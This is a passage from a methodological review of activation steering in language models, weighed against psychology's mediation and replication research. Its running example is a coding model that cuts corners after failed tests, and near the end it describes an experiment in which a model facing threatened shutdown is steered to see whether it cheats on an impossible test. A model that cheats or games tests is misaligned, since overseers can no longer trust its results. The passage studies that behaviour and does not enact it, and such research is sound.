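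The low figures for ordinary interventions are reassuring only about routes this test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, a contribution above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. If steering worked mostly through unusual combinations of individually normal neurons, the figure would still be about 0.2%.

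Steering a model's emotions is also very different from choosing between "he" and "she". Jeong added emotion vectors at every layer while the model wrote whole passages, which gives the edits many more chances to push later neurons out of range. That risk also depends on how large the vector is compared with the differences between natural runs.

A team with a "frustration" vector could adapt the downstream test by recording the ranges of later neurons' activity when the unsteered model cuts corners, then keeping those neurons within the same ranges during steering. If the corner-cutting stopped, the vector was probably working through activity that natural corner-cutting doesn't involve. If it continued, the team could rule out the hidden route that is easiest to detect, in which the effect depends on neurons leaving those ranges. They still wouldn't know whether the unsteered model is in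 anything like the "frustration" state when it cuts corners.

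## Does the model use the same state when nobody steers it?

Suppose the coding model cuts corners more often after its first attempt fails the tests. The "frustration" team might explain this by saying that failing the tests frustrates the model, and that frustration makes it cut corners. Frustration would then be a *mediator*, a state through which a cause produces its effect. With X for the failed tests, M for frustration and Y for corner-cutting, the explanation is

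X → M → Y

Steering changes M directly, so it tests only whether frustration leads to corner-cutting, not whether failed tests frustrate the model. Claim 4, that the model uses the state to produce the behaviour in natural runs, requires that both links hold and involve the same state.

If separate influences add up,

effect of X on Y = ab + c

where a is how far X moves M, b is the effect on Y of one unit of M, and c is whatever X does to Y by other routes. Suppose failed tests raise corner-cutting from 12% to 30%, and adding 10 units of the vector raises it from 12% to 41%, or 2.9 points per unit. If failing the tests moves the activation 0.5 units along the vector, frustration explains about 1.5 of the 18 points. If it moves the activation 6 units, frustration explains about 17. The steering result is the same in both cases.

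### Measuring a mediator or manipulating it

Psychologists often test such a chain by manipulating X, measuring M and Y, and using regression to estimate how much of the effect passes through M. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, argue that the field overuses this method. Its evidence that M causes Y is only a correlation, which a third variable may explain. The analysis can also find an effect through M simply because the measures of M and Y capture the same thing.

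When researchers can both measure and manipulate the mediator, Spencer and colleagues prefer a separate experiment for each link in the causal chain. Their example is a 1974 study by Word, Zanna and Cooper of how stereotypes can harm job applicants. In the first experiment, white participants interviewed Black and white applicants, who were working with the researchers, and behaved more distantly towards the Black applicants. In the second, trained interviewers treated white applicants in one of the two ways observed in the first. The applicants treated more distantly performed worse.

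A steering study corresponds to the second interview experiment. The "frustration" team would still need the equivalent of the first, which would show that failed tests produce the state. For this design, Spencer and colleagues also require that the mediator researchers measure be the same variable as the one they manipulate. Word and colleagues could watch how interviewers behaved and copy it, but it is harder to show that a vector matches what failed tests do to the model.

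Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, agree that experiments are better than correlations for studying mediation. But they warn that even experiments face threats specific to mediation, and conclude that learning about mediators is "far more difficult than previous research suggests". A major difficulty is that manipulating a mediator rarely changes only that mediator. For example, an interviewer trained to be distant may also seem bored. Steering has the same problem whenever a vector is fat-handed, meaning that it changes more than its target.

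Averages can mislead too, even when the manipulation is clean. Suppose failed tests frustrate the model only on easy tasks, and frustration causes corner-cutting only on hard ones. If half the tasks are easy, both effects appear in the averages, but failed tests never cause corner-cutting through frustration. Researchers can check for this in a language model by measuring both effects on every task, although in human studies it is hard to find out whether both occur in the same person.

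*The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, a later paper by Bullock and Green, proposes implicit-mediation analysis. In this method, researchers add or remove features of the treatment, according to a summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content from Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*. The "frustration" team could vary how harshly the error messages are worded, or how many attempts fail, and see which changes affect corner-cutting. Every run would remain unsteered, though the team would have to infer the mediator from which features mattered. Imai and colleagues (2011) offer a method for assessing how sensitive a conclusion about mechanisms is to violations of a key assumption.

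### Adding a state and removing it

Researchers can also interfere with the mediator while the original cause is still present. Spencer and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Zanna and Cooper (1974). People who freely choose to write an essay against their own views tend to shift towards the position they argued for, supposedly because the contradiction makes them uncomfortably tense. Zanna and Cooper gave the writers an inert pill. Those told it would make them tense did not shift their views, presumably because they blamed the pill for the tension. Those told it would relax them shifted more than usual.

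Adding a steering vector tests *sufficiency*, whether the edit is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing the direction in natural runs tests *necessity*, whether the behaviour depends on it. For a vector v of length one, researchers can remove an activation's component along v with

h' = h − (h · v)v

If this reduced corner-cutting after failed tests from 30% to 12%, the effect of failing the tests would depend on something along v. That would be better evidence for claim 4 than any result from adding v, because the corner-cutting arose without steering.

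A state that the model really uses can still fail one of these tests. Suppose two states, A and B, both occur in natural runs and both contribute to the behaviour:

| How the model combines A and B | Adding A alone | Removing A when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Produces the behaviour | Changes nothing |
| Both are needed | Changes nothing | Stops the behaviour |

A removal test can also mislead when it succeeds. The behavior may disappear because removing the direction took away something the model needs for many tasks, or because the removal left the model with an activation so unusual that it fails for unrelated reasons. Removal also can't show that the direction represents frustration rather than, say, haste.

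### An edit that the model carries into its next step

Shih and colleagues built a task in which they knew what a real change of state should do. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves were made, and a hidden bit, 0 or 1, which also depends on their order. The task has two versions, Q8 and D8, each following the rules of a mathematical group with eight elements.

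They then edited the activation at the token that gives the current hidden bit. They added the mean activation for the state with the opposite bit minus the mean for the actual state, restricted to 16 directions that they call a register. The text still showed the old bit. The model should apply the next move to the edited bit if it had stored a state there, but it could ignore the move if it had stored only an answer.

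On test items where the edited and original states led to different next bits, the model's prediction followed the edited state 80% of the time in Q8 and 91% in D8. With random edits confined to the same number of directions, it did so about 2% of the time.

A move-swap control tests whether the edit supplied a state or just an answer. Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the move. Suppose that state should lead to a 1 after one move and a 0 after another. A vector that only favoured "1" would be right after the first move and wrong after the second. The model's predictions matched the move it received more often than the alternative, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 in D8.

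Another control used a register copied from a real run in which the next bit had been different, to check whether the edit carried over that run's continuation. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B also followed the edited state, in 93% and 94% of cases. When the Qwen model wrote its own intermediate states, the edit still affected later ones, though less reliably in Q8.

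Being able to read the hidden bit from an activation was not enough to predict whether editing it would work. The bit was perfectly readable at the edited token in all three versions of the Qwen model, but the edit worked only in the version trained to write intermediate states. The original model and the version trained to give only final answers stayed at chance. A probe that accurately detects frustration in a model's activations could likewise be detecting something the model doesn't use.

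The register passes a much stricter test than a change in behaviour, and ordinary text does put the model in the states that the edit imitates. But another result complicates the step to claim 4. In Q8, blocking a single attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited continuation. With the link blocked and no edit, the model still predicted the correct next bit 82% of the time. Shih and colleagues treat this as a sign that blocking the link did no general damage, but it also means that ordinary predictions mostly don't need the link.

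The model presumably has another way to find the next bit. The edit seems to interfere with that too, because edited runs split almost evenly between the edited and original continuations when the link is blocked, instead of returning to the original. This looks like the "either one is enough" case, in which the model can use a state without depending on any single route from it.

### Function vectors

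Most steering experiments have no known rule for what should happen next, so Shih and colleagues devised a weaker test for *function vectors*. Earlier researchers had found these vectors while studying how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. For instance, a model given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" should answer "dirty" without being told to give opposites.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the model that carries the task. Each attention step consists of several heads, which work in parallel and bring in different information from other tokens. Todd and colleagues built a function vector as follows:

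1. Average each head's output over prompts whose examples show the task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts so that the examples no longer show a task.
3. Insert one head's average output into runs on the shuffled prompts, and measure how much the correct answer gains in probability. Repeat this for every head.
4. Add together the average outputs of the heads that helped most.

Adding the vectors to prompts without examples raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary text, such as an unfinished statement about what a word means. Because the heads' outputs came from runs without steering, the vector plausibly puts the model into the state it normally reaches after reading the examples.

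Shih and colleagues tested this in two settings, which they chose because steering worked well there. Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish. They ran each of 64 new prompts per model twice, once with correct examples and once with the answers shuffled. They then edited the last token's activation in the shuffled run.

In the reference edit, they replaced that activation with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made the model prefer the correct answer on all 64 prompts. Each score below is the increase in the model's preference for the correct answer over a fixed alternative, divided by the increase from the reference edit.

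| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct prompt's activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, stretched to the function vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
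| Random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the model's activations on the shuffled and correct prompts at the chosen layer. At full strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural size in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to natural size, the vectors had almost no effect. They conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the activation the model would naturally have at that layer.

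### What the natural-size test adds

The tiny effects at natural size are about what one would expect if the effect of a vector were simply proportional to its length:

Qwen: 0.544 / 77 ≈ 0.007, and the measured effect was 0.007

Llama: 0.824 / 26 ≈ 0.03, and the measured effect was 0.017

The Llama figure is lower than predicted, but its 95% interval runs from −0.002 to 0.035, which includes the predicted 0.03. The Qwen interval runs from about 0 to 0.016, so the close match there could be luck.

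If a vector's effect is proportional to its length, the failure at natural size would follow from the steering vectors being so long and would not be a separate finding. The results also show no sign of a hidden pathway that activates only at high strength, as in pernicious divergence. Such a pathway should make the small vector's effect weaker than its length predicts, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out.

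The result still matters for mediation because, in the formula ab + c, a large steering effect can come from a small b multiplied by a very large push. If natural runs move the activation only 1/77 as far as steering does, the same b explains less than 1% of the reference effect in Qwen, even if the whole natural change lies along the vector. A steering study that reports only the effect at full strength omits how far natural runs move the activation relative to the push, which readers need to calculate this share.

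Shih and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 15 for Qwen and 10 for Llama, values they selected on separate prompts. These multipliers account for much of the excess length. Without them, the vectors would still have been about 5 times as long as the natural change for Qwen and 2.6 times for Llama.

### The limits of testing one place

The correct prompt's own activation also had almost no effect when the researchers inserted it at only the chosen layer, so even a perfect copy of the natural state would have failed at that layer and token. Either the task information was elsewhere, or the model had not yet moved it to the last token.

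The way the vectors were built supports the second explanation. If the head labels list the layer first, as is usual, the Qwen vector combines heads from layers 16, 17 and 18, and the Llama vector comes from a head in layer 13. But the researchers added the vectors at layers 7 and 8, respectively, where those heads would not yet have produced any output in natural runs. The comparison therefore shows that the vector was added early and was much too large, but it doesn't show that the model never uses similar information later. Repeating the comparison just after the heads' own layers would be fairer.

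Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the natural state could be at another token, spread over several activations or built in later layers. They also studied only one task and one layer in each model, so the difference between Qwen and Llama may reflect the task or the layer.

In Qwen, the natural change worked about as well as the function vector when scaled to the same length. But the vector for the other task worked too, so neither result shows that Qwen responded to the content of the task. In Llama, only the correct function vector had a clear positive effect, and the scaled natural change did not reproduce it. The natural change therefore failed to match the more specific of the two function vectors, which suggests that a vector can pass an equal-norm control without recreating a natural state.

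The researchers also added function vectors at their usual layer and subtracted them at a later layer. In all 14 cases they tested, early subtraction eliminated the task-specific effect. The effect mostly survived only if the vector stayed in place until layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. They found no sign that the model quickly turns the vector into a lasting state of its own. However, the result is also what we would expect if later layers read the task directly from the residual stream, because subtracting the vector would erase the state before they could read it.

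The vectors had little effect when added only after the last layer (−0.032 in Qwen and 0.057 in Llama), which suggests they didn't work just by directly favouring certain words. Shih and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from that set of measurements, because a related control vector narrowly missed its required length.

### The same behaviour through a different edit

The Q8 task allows a more direct comparison because the researchers knew where the model kept a state it used in that task. A function vector built for the task produced the intended next state on 64% of test items, compared with 80% for the register edit, so the two edits would look similar in a behavioural test.

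The function vector and the register edit differed inside the model. The function vector was 2.19 times as long, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the register's 16 directions. The cosine between the two edits was typically 0.25. Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector did not work by writing directly to the register.

The numbers leave more room for the register than this suggests. A vector 2.19 times as long, at a cosine of 0.254, moves the activation about

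2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56

times as far in the direction of the register edit as that edit itself does. So the function vector may have made more than half of the register edit along with a great deal else. To find out whether that part did the work, researchers could remove it from the function vector and test the remainder.

### One concept, several states

A model may also use different states for the same concept on different kinds of input. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for seven concepts, such as opposites and plurals, across three prompt formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

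Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same concept. In one example, the task was to give the opposite of "salty". An English function vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French one raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the multiple-choice one mainly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

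Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads that gave similar outputs for the same concept regardless of format. They added up these heads' outputs to get what they call concept vectors. All three concept vectors for opposites raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 to 54 points. Overall, though, concept vectors had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched. In each model, the top 20 heads of each kind had at most four in common.

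Todd and colleagues had found function vectors robust to changes in the wording and punctuation of the examples. The two findings are compatible, because switching to multiple choice changes the task much more than new punctuation does. But together they make "the state for opposites" ambiguous, because the heads with the strongest effect on answers carry a good deal of information about format, while the heads that represent the concept most consistently have less effect. Similarly, a frustration vector made from stories might not match the state, if any, that affects how the model writes code.

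### When different vectors have the same effect

Even within one format, several different vectors may have the same steering effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that adding a direction that later layers don't use leaves the output unchanged, at least when the addition is small. A team could therefore find a vector that has exactly the right effect but points partly in directions that play no role in the behaviour.

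How much this matters in practice depends on how many directions later layers ignore. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number from the spread of activations over 200 prompts. They found appreciable variation along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen, and took the rest to have no measurable effect on the output. But later layers might respond strongly to a direction along which activations rarely vary, and they acknowledge that they did not directly check the link between variation and effect on the output. If they used one activation per prompt, they also could not have found more than 200 dimensions with 200 prompts.

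Their comparison of the models' raw next-token scores suggests that later layers do not ignore most directions. In Qwen, steering towards formality moved these scores by a distance of 43.7, and adding a vector of the same length at right angles to the steering vector moved them another 40.9. Across the five traits, the added vector moved the scores 85% to 105% as far as steering did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. The trait classifiers had detected little difference, so the added vectors probably changed other aspects of the output.

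Adding a vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. In Qwen, the first change was 0.67 to 0.73 times the second. Venkatesh and Kurapath read this as support for equivalence, but a similar ratio could appear even if the model responds to both vectors. Replacing a vector removes one effect and introduces another. If the two effects are equally large and unrelated, the combined change is √2 times as large as either, which gives a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

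Behaviour under steering cannot always identify the state, as the algebra shows, but unsteered runs provide other evidence. Vectors with identical steering effects can give different readings on the same unsteered text, as the two vectors in the toy model did. Researchers can also record how the activation changes when a natural cause is present and copy that change into another run, without choosing a vector in advance.

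### The case for a shared belief

The best case that prompts and steering do change the same state comes from Bigelow and colleagues. If examples in a prompt and steering both change the model's belief in a persona, as they argue, then ordinary input acts on the very state that the vector changes. Their full formula is

log odds of the concept = b + kα + γN^(1−δ)

where b is the starting log odds, α is the steering strength, k is the effect of one unit of it, and N is the number of examples. The numbers γ and δ describe how quickly evidence accumulates, with each new example usually adding less than the one before.

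The formula predicts that persona-matching answers will follow an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate, and another as steering gets stronger. It also predicts that the two influences add in log odds, so steering changes the number of examples needed to reach even odds by a predictable amount.

If b is −4, k and γ are 1, and δ is 0.5, the log odds are −4 + α + √N, which reach zero when N = (4 − α)². Without steering, the persona reaches a 50% chance after 16 examples. With a steering strength of 1 it takes 9 examples, and with a strength of 2 it takes 4. A small change in strength can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour when the prompt contains many examples.

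The observed turning points matched the predicted ones well, with correlations across the five personas of 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The formula also predicted answer probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.98) and in a task where models had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative text (0.96). It did somewhat less well on traits the model already tended to show (0.87).

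Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula only to average behaviour, not to individual answers. At high steering strengths, the share of persona-matching answers fell towards 50%, even after many examples. In one smaller model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. They suggest that the model may represent belief non-linearly, that their method may have failed to find the right vector, or that the model may not represent the concept.

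Within its range, the account explains how a certain amount of steering can stand in for a certain number of examples, which a list of separate steering effects would not explain. But a good fit can't show that steering and examples work through one belief, because the effects of two separate mechanisms can also add up exactly, like the flow from two taps that fill a bath through separate pipes.

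Evidence from inside the model is mixed. If a single direction represented belief in the persona, a steering vector built from prompts with examples should resemble one built from prompts without any. Bigelow and colleagues found that the similarity dropped suddenly after the first example. When they scaled the vectors to the same length, those built with examples also had weaker effects, which they call counter-intuitive. The examples may have changed much else in the activations, so these results don't rule out a single direction. Mishra and colleagues found that activations from prompts with many examples were further from steered activations, which is ambiguous for the same reason.

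A better test would use more than one outcome. If steering and examples work only through the same belief, then a steering strength and a number of examples that produce equal belief should have equal effects on everything that depends on it. Fan's two gratitude inductions came close to such a test and failed it, since they produced different levels of elevation even when gratitude ratings were equal. For personas, researchers could match steering and examples on one set of yes-or-no questions, then compare how the model writes stories or gives advice. If steering and examples changed the yes-or-no answers by separate routes, there would be no particular reason to expect their effects on stories or advice to match.

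## Do mood and steering effects hold up when the study is repeated?

The tests so far only work if a steering effect is stable enough for another team to reproduce. Psychologists once assumed that mood effects were this stable. Since about 2010, large replications have found that several of the best-known effects are close to zero, but a failed replication doesn't always mean that the original theory was wrong.

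### Mood and satisfaction with life

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, tested whether people judge their lives by their current mood. In the first of two experiments, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event in detail and then rated their satisfaction with life. They did this in a small, dark, soundproof room, according to Schwarz and Clore's *Mood as Information* (2003). The experimenters told some students that the room made people tense and depressed, others that it made people elated, and the rest nothing. Students who blamed the room for their sadness would not be expected to take it as a sign that their lives were going badly.

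In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days and asked about their lives, sometimes after drawing attention to the weather. In both experiments, people in a good mood reported more satisfaction than people in a bad one. But the effect of a bad mood disappeared when people could blame the mood on the room or the weather.

Each experiment had six conditions, which leaves about 10 people per condition in the first and 14 in the second. According to Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, studies of mood and life satisfaction had an average of 11 people per condition and typically found effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations. Lucas finds such large effects implausible, because the induction has to change mood before mood can change the judgement:

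effect on satisfaction = (effect of induction on mood) × (effect of mood on satisfaction)

If an induction raises mood by 1.3 standard deviations, about the average for all procedures, and each standard deviation of mood raises satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, then satisfaction should rise by 0.26. An effect of 2 would be larger than the effect on mood itself. This estimate holds only if the induction works through mood alone. Describing a happy event might also raise satisfaction by reminding people of other good things in their lives, but Schwarz and Clore's results are evidence against this, since the sad memories had little effect on students who blamed the room for their feelings.

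Yap, Lucas and colleagues (2017) ran nine replications with samples five to ten times as large as the originals. Most of the effects were not significant. The average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average.

Small samples help explain how the literature could have been so far off. With 11 people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.89 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true effect is 0.15 standard deviations, a study that small can reach significance only by overestimating the effect about sixfold. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need around 700 people per group.

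*Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) reports that the original weather experiment found a difference of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale between sunny and rainy days, or about one standard deviation. That is larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people whose spouse died. When other researchers matched weather records to 90,000 answers from an Australian survey, they found essentially no effect. A study of almost a million Americans found no effect either.

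Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, and that the surveys did not measure mood. If ordinary rain doesn't put people in a bad mood, the surveys can't show whether bad moods make people less satisfied. Simonsohn replied that the original result is surprising partly because it is hard to change people's moods through weather. The surveys are strong evidence against an effect of everyday weather on reported satisfaction, but they don't test the effect of mood. A study by Eid and Diener (2004), which Lucas describes, is more relevant to mood. They measured mood and satisfaction repeatedly over three months and found that mood varied considerably but satisfaction did not.

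### Disgust and moral judgement

Incidental disgust is disgust from a source unrelated to what a person is judging, such as a bad smell in the room. Some psychologists think people mistake this feeling for moral disapproval. In an experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral and then rated how wrong the behaviour was in six short stories. Those who had the bitter drink gave harsher ratings.

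Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* On average, disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, and disgusting tastes and smells had the strongest effects. But researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, so the average of available studies is probably too high. When Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, so new data are more convincing.

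In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) repeated the drink experiment in several laboratories, with 1,137 people in total. They had chosen a favourable case, since taste was among the inductions that had seemed to work best. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the result as a failure in its entry *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*. Some effects went in the opposite direction, every 95% interval included zero, and the data favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

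### Smiling and amusement

The facial feedback hypothesis holds that a person's facial expression influences what they feel. Strack, Martin and Stepper (1988) had people hold a pen between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, or between their lips, which prevents one. Those with the pen between their teeth rated cartoons 0.82 points funnier on a ten-point scale. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 people. They found an average difference of 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.16.

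Strack pointed out that the laboratories, unlike the original study, had filmed their participants to check that they held the pen correctly. He argued that being watched might make people rely less on their feelings. Noah, Schul and Mayo (2018) later found the effect without a camera but not with one, so the filming may have interfered with the effect, though that finding needs replicating too.

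Coles and colleagues (2022) then tested the hypothesis with 3,878 people in 19 countries, in a collaboration that included supporters and critics of the idea. People copied a photograph of a smiling actor, followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, or held a pen in their mouths. The first two methods made people report more happiness, while the evidence for the pen was inconclusive. People who copy a smile may well guess what the experimenter expects, so the two methods that worked are also more open to demand effects than the pen.

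The 2016 and 2022 results are compatible. The 2016 pen study asked people how funny a cartoon was, while Coles and colleagues asked in 2022 how happy people felt. A smile could make people slightly happier without making cartoons seem noticeably funnier, and a pen may be a poor way to produce a smile.

### Two ways for a replication to fail

A replication can fail because the induction didn't produce the intended state, or because it did and the state had no effect on the outcome. These invented results for a disgust experiment, in standard deviations, show the difference:

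| Study | Rise in disgust | Rise in harshness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Replication with a mild drink | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Replication with a revolting drink | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Both replications found little harshness (last column), but only the one with the revolting drink is evidence against the theory. That drink produced as much disgust as the original and almost no harshness. The mild drink produced a tenth of the disgust and a tenth of the harshness, as the original result predicts, so that replication shows only that the drink was a poor induction. Distinguishing these cases requires a manipulation check, which provides the disgust measurements in the middle column.

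*The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) reports that its procedures induced good and bad moods in most participants, but their answers about work, health and personality changed little or not at all. A replication gave the same result. Mageras and colleagues report that the induction itself partly failed, since a sizeable proportion of their online participants felt no happier after a cheerful film.

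A study can confirm that it changed people's mood and still be too small to detect an effect on the outcome. With 50 people per group, a 1.3-standard-deviation change in mood is easy to detect, but the study will usually miss a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations on the outcome, because chance alone produces differences of about 0.2.

Steering studies can fail in the same two ways. A sadness vector may not make a new model's writing sadder, or it may make the writing sadder without changing how the model plays a card game. Most studies of steering's reliability measure only whether a vector changes the behaviour it was built to change. They therefore test claim 1, that adding the vector changes behaviour, and the stronger claims depend on that claim.

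### How reliable is steering?

With random sampling switched off, anyone who runs the same code on the same prompts should get nearly the same result. Such a rerun catches mistakes in the report but provides no new evidence about the effect. A real replication needs new prompts, new texts for building the vector, or a new model.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that Tan and colleagues (2024) found that some behaviours could not be steered at all, and that vectors often worked poorly when the prompts changed. Even vectors that worked on average had no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others.

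Tan and colleagues measured *steerability* as the slope of a straight line fitted to the average log odds at each steering strength. The log odds compare the answer that matches the behaviour with the answer that doesn't, and the average is taken over prompts. A steerability of 1 means that the average log odds rise by 1 for each unit of steering strength. But four prompts with slopes of 3, 2, 1 and −2 also average 1, even though the vector moves the fourth the wrong way. Anyone making a claim about how a model produces a behaviour needs to explain that fourth prompt.

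In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested whether steering effects hold up across as many as 36 models from 14 families. They did not test the usual difference-of-averages vectors. One method they tested, DoLa, changes the model's next-token probabilities by contrasting its last layer with an earlier one. The original DoLa paper reported that this raised a Llama model's score on a truthfulness test from 0.41 to 0.64. Da Silva and colleagues corrected an error in how that paper computed the scores and got 0.52 instead of 0.64. In nine other models, only one score rose by more than 0.01, and two fell.

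They also tested function vectors, which carry a task such as giving opposites, and the related *task vectors*. A task vector is the activation at one layer after a prompt with five examples. Researchers put it in place of the activation in a prompt without examples. The table shows the percentage of all model and task combinations in which each method recovered a given share of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples in the prompt.

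| Method | Over 50% recovered | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

All the rows use the best layer for each model and task, so the results already favor steering. Even after an extensive search, about a quarter of the combinations recovered less than half of the accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or attention heads, and found no clear pattern.

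The search also weakened the claim behind function vectors, that a small number of attention heads carry the task. In GPT-J, about 10 heads were enough. But when a Mistral model had to name the capitals of countries, the vector had no useful effect until it combined 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. A mechanism found in one model may be organized differently in another, even when both give the right answer.

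### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun tested difference-of-averages vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat to find out why some steer more reliably than others. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired texts pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

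Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor is a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance of set A + total variance of set B)

The total variance of a set is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in its activations. In the two-number model from the start of this report, the frustration vector (3, 1) has a squared length of 10. Each number has a variance of 1 in each set of texts, so each set has a total variance of 2 and the ratio is 10/(2 + 2) = 2.5. If the averages stayed the same but the standard deviations tripled, each variance would be 9 and the ratio would fall to 10/36, or about 0.28.

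The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability across models, datasets and layers, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets or between layers. They tested only multiple-choice questions, and they note that an unknown third factor could cause both good separation and good steering.

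They also built artificial activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. In these, the ratio correlated strongly (0.91) with how well the steering vector recovered that direction. But the two sets in the artificial data differed systematically only in the concept, while real texts often differ in other ways too, as Fan's texts about gratitude and morning routines did. A high ratio is therefore a reason to expect that a vector will work, but not that it represents the concept it is named after.

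### Picking the best of many settings

A steering researcher has to choose a layer, a strength, a prompt and usually a judge to score the answers. If the researcher tries many combinations and reports the best, the result will look better than it should, even if the researcher carried out each run honestly.

Suppose a vector has no effect at all. The model cheats on 25% of runs with or without it, and a team runs each setting 50 times. By chance, the observed rate will typically miss 25% by about

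√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06

or 6 percentage points. The team tries five layers at four strengths, which makes 20 settings. The highest of the 20 rates will be about 36% on average, so a useless vector seems to raise cheating by 11 points. Adding three versions of the prompt makes 60 settings and pushes the best rate to about 39%.

| Settings tried | Average best cheating rate | Chance of a "significant" rise | Chance of a "significant" change in either direction |
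|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| 20 | 36% | 40% | 64% |
| 60 | 39% | 78% | 95% |

These figures assume that the settings give independent results and that the team knows the unsteered rate exactly. But neighbouring layers and strengths tend to give similar results, so the inflation is usually smaller. A second judge adds more choices, though the two judges will partly agree because they read the same answers.

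Da Silva and colleagues ran a far larger search. They tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 settings in a model with 32 layers, and scored each on 50 word pairs. Some of the improvement from 20% to 52% in the table above is probably real, because function vectors can be too short to have much effect at their default strength. But some of it is luck, because they took the best score for each model and task. They wanted to show that the methods often fail, so this inflation makes their conclusion more cautious, though it would make a paper arguing that a method works less cautious.

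Searching for the best setting is harmless if the team then tests that setting on new prompts, as Shih and colleagues did. In the example, the rate on those prompts would fall back to about 25%.

### Does calm make a model cheat?

*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates how much a conclusion can depend on such choices. The experiment used only one small model, Gemma-2-2B, and the forum's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with the help of a language model. The post is therefore weak evidence about emotions in language models, but its tables are detailed enough to show the problem.

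The prompt told the model that it was on the last of eight attempts at an impossible coding test and would face shutdown if it failed. Each task offered a different way to cheat. The author made one vector from stories about calm and desperate characters and another from stories about confident and anxious ones, then steered with both together. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer used a cheat. Each condition had 50 answers, and steering strengths are fractions of a typical activation's length.

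| Way to cheat | No steering | Strength −0.15 (desperate and anxious) | +0.05 | +0.15 (calm and confident) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
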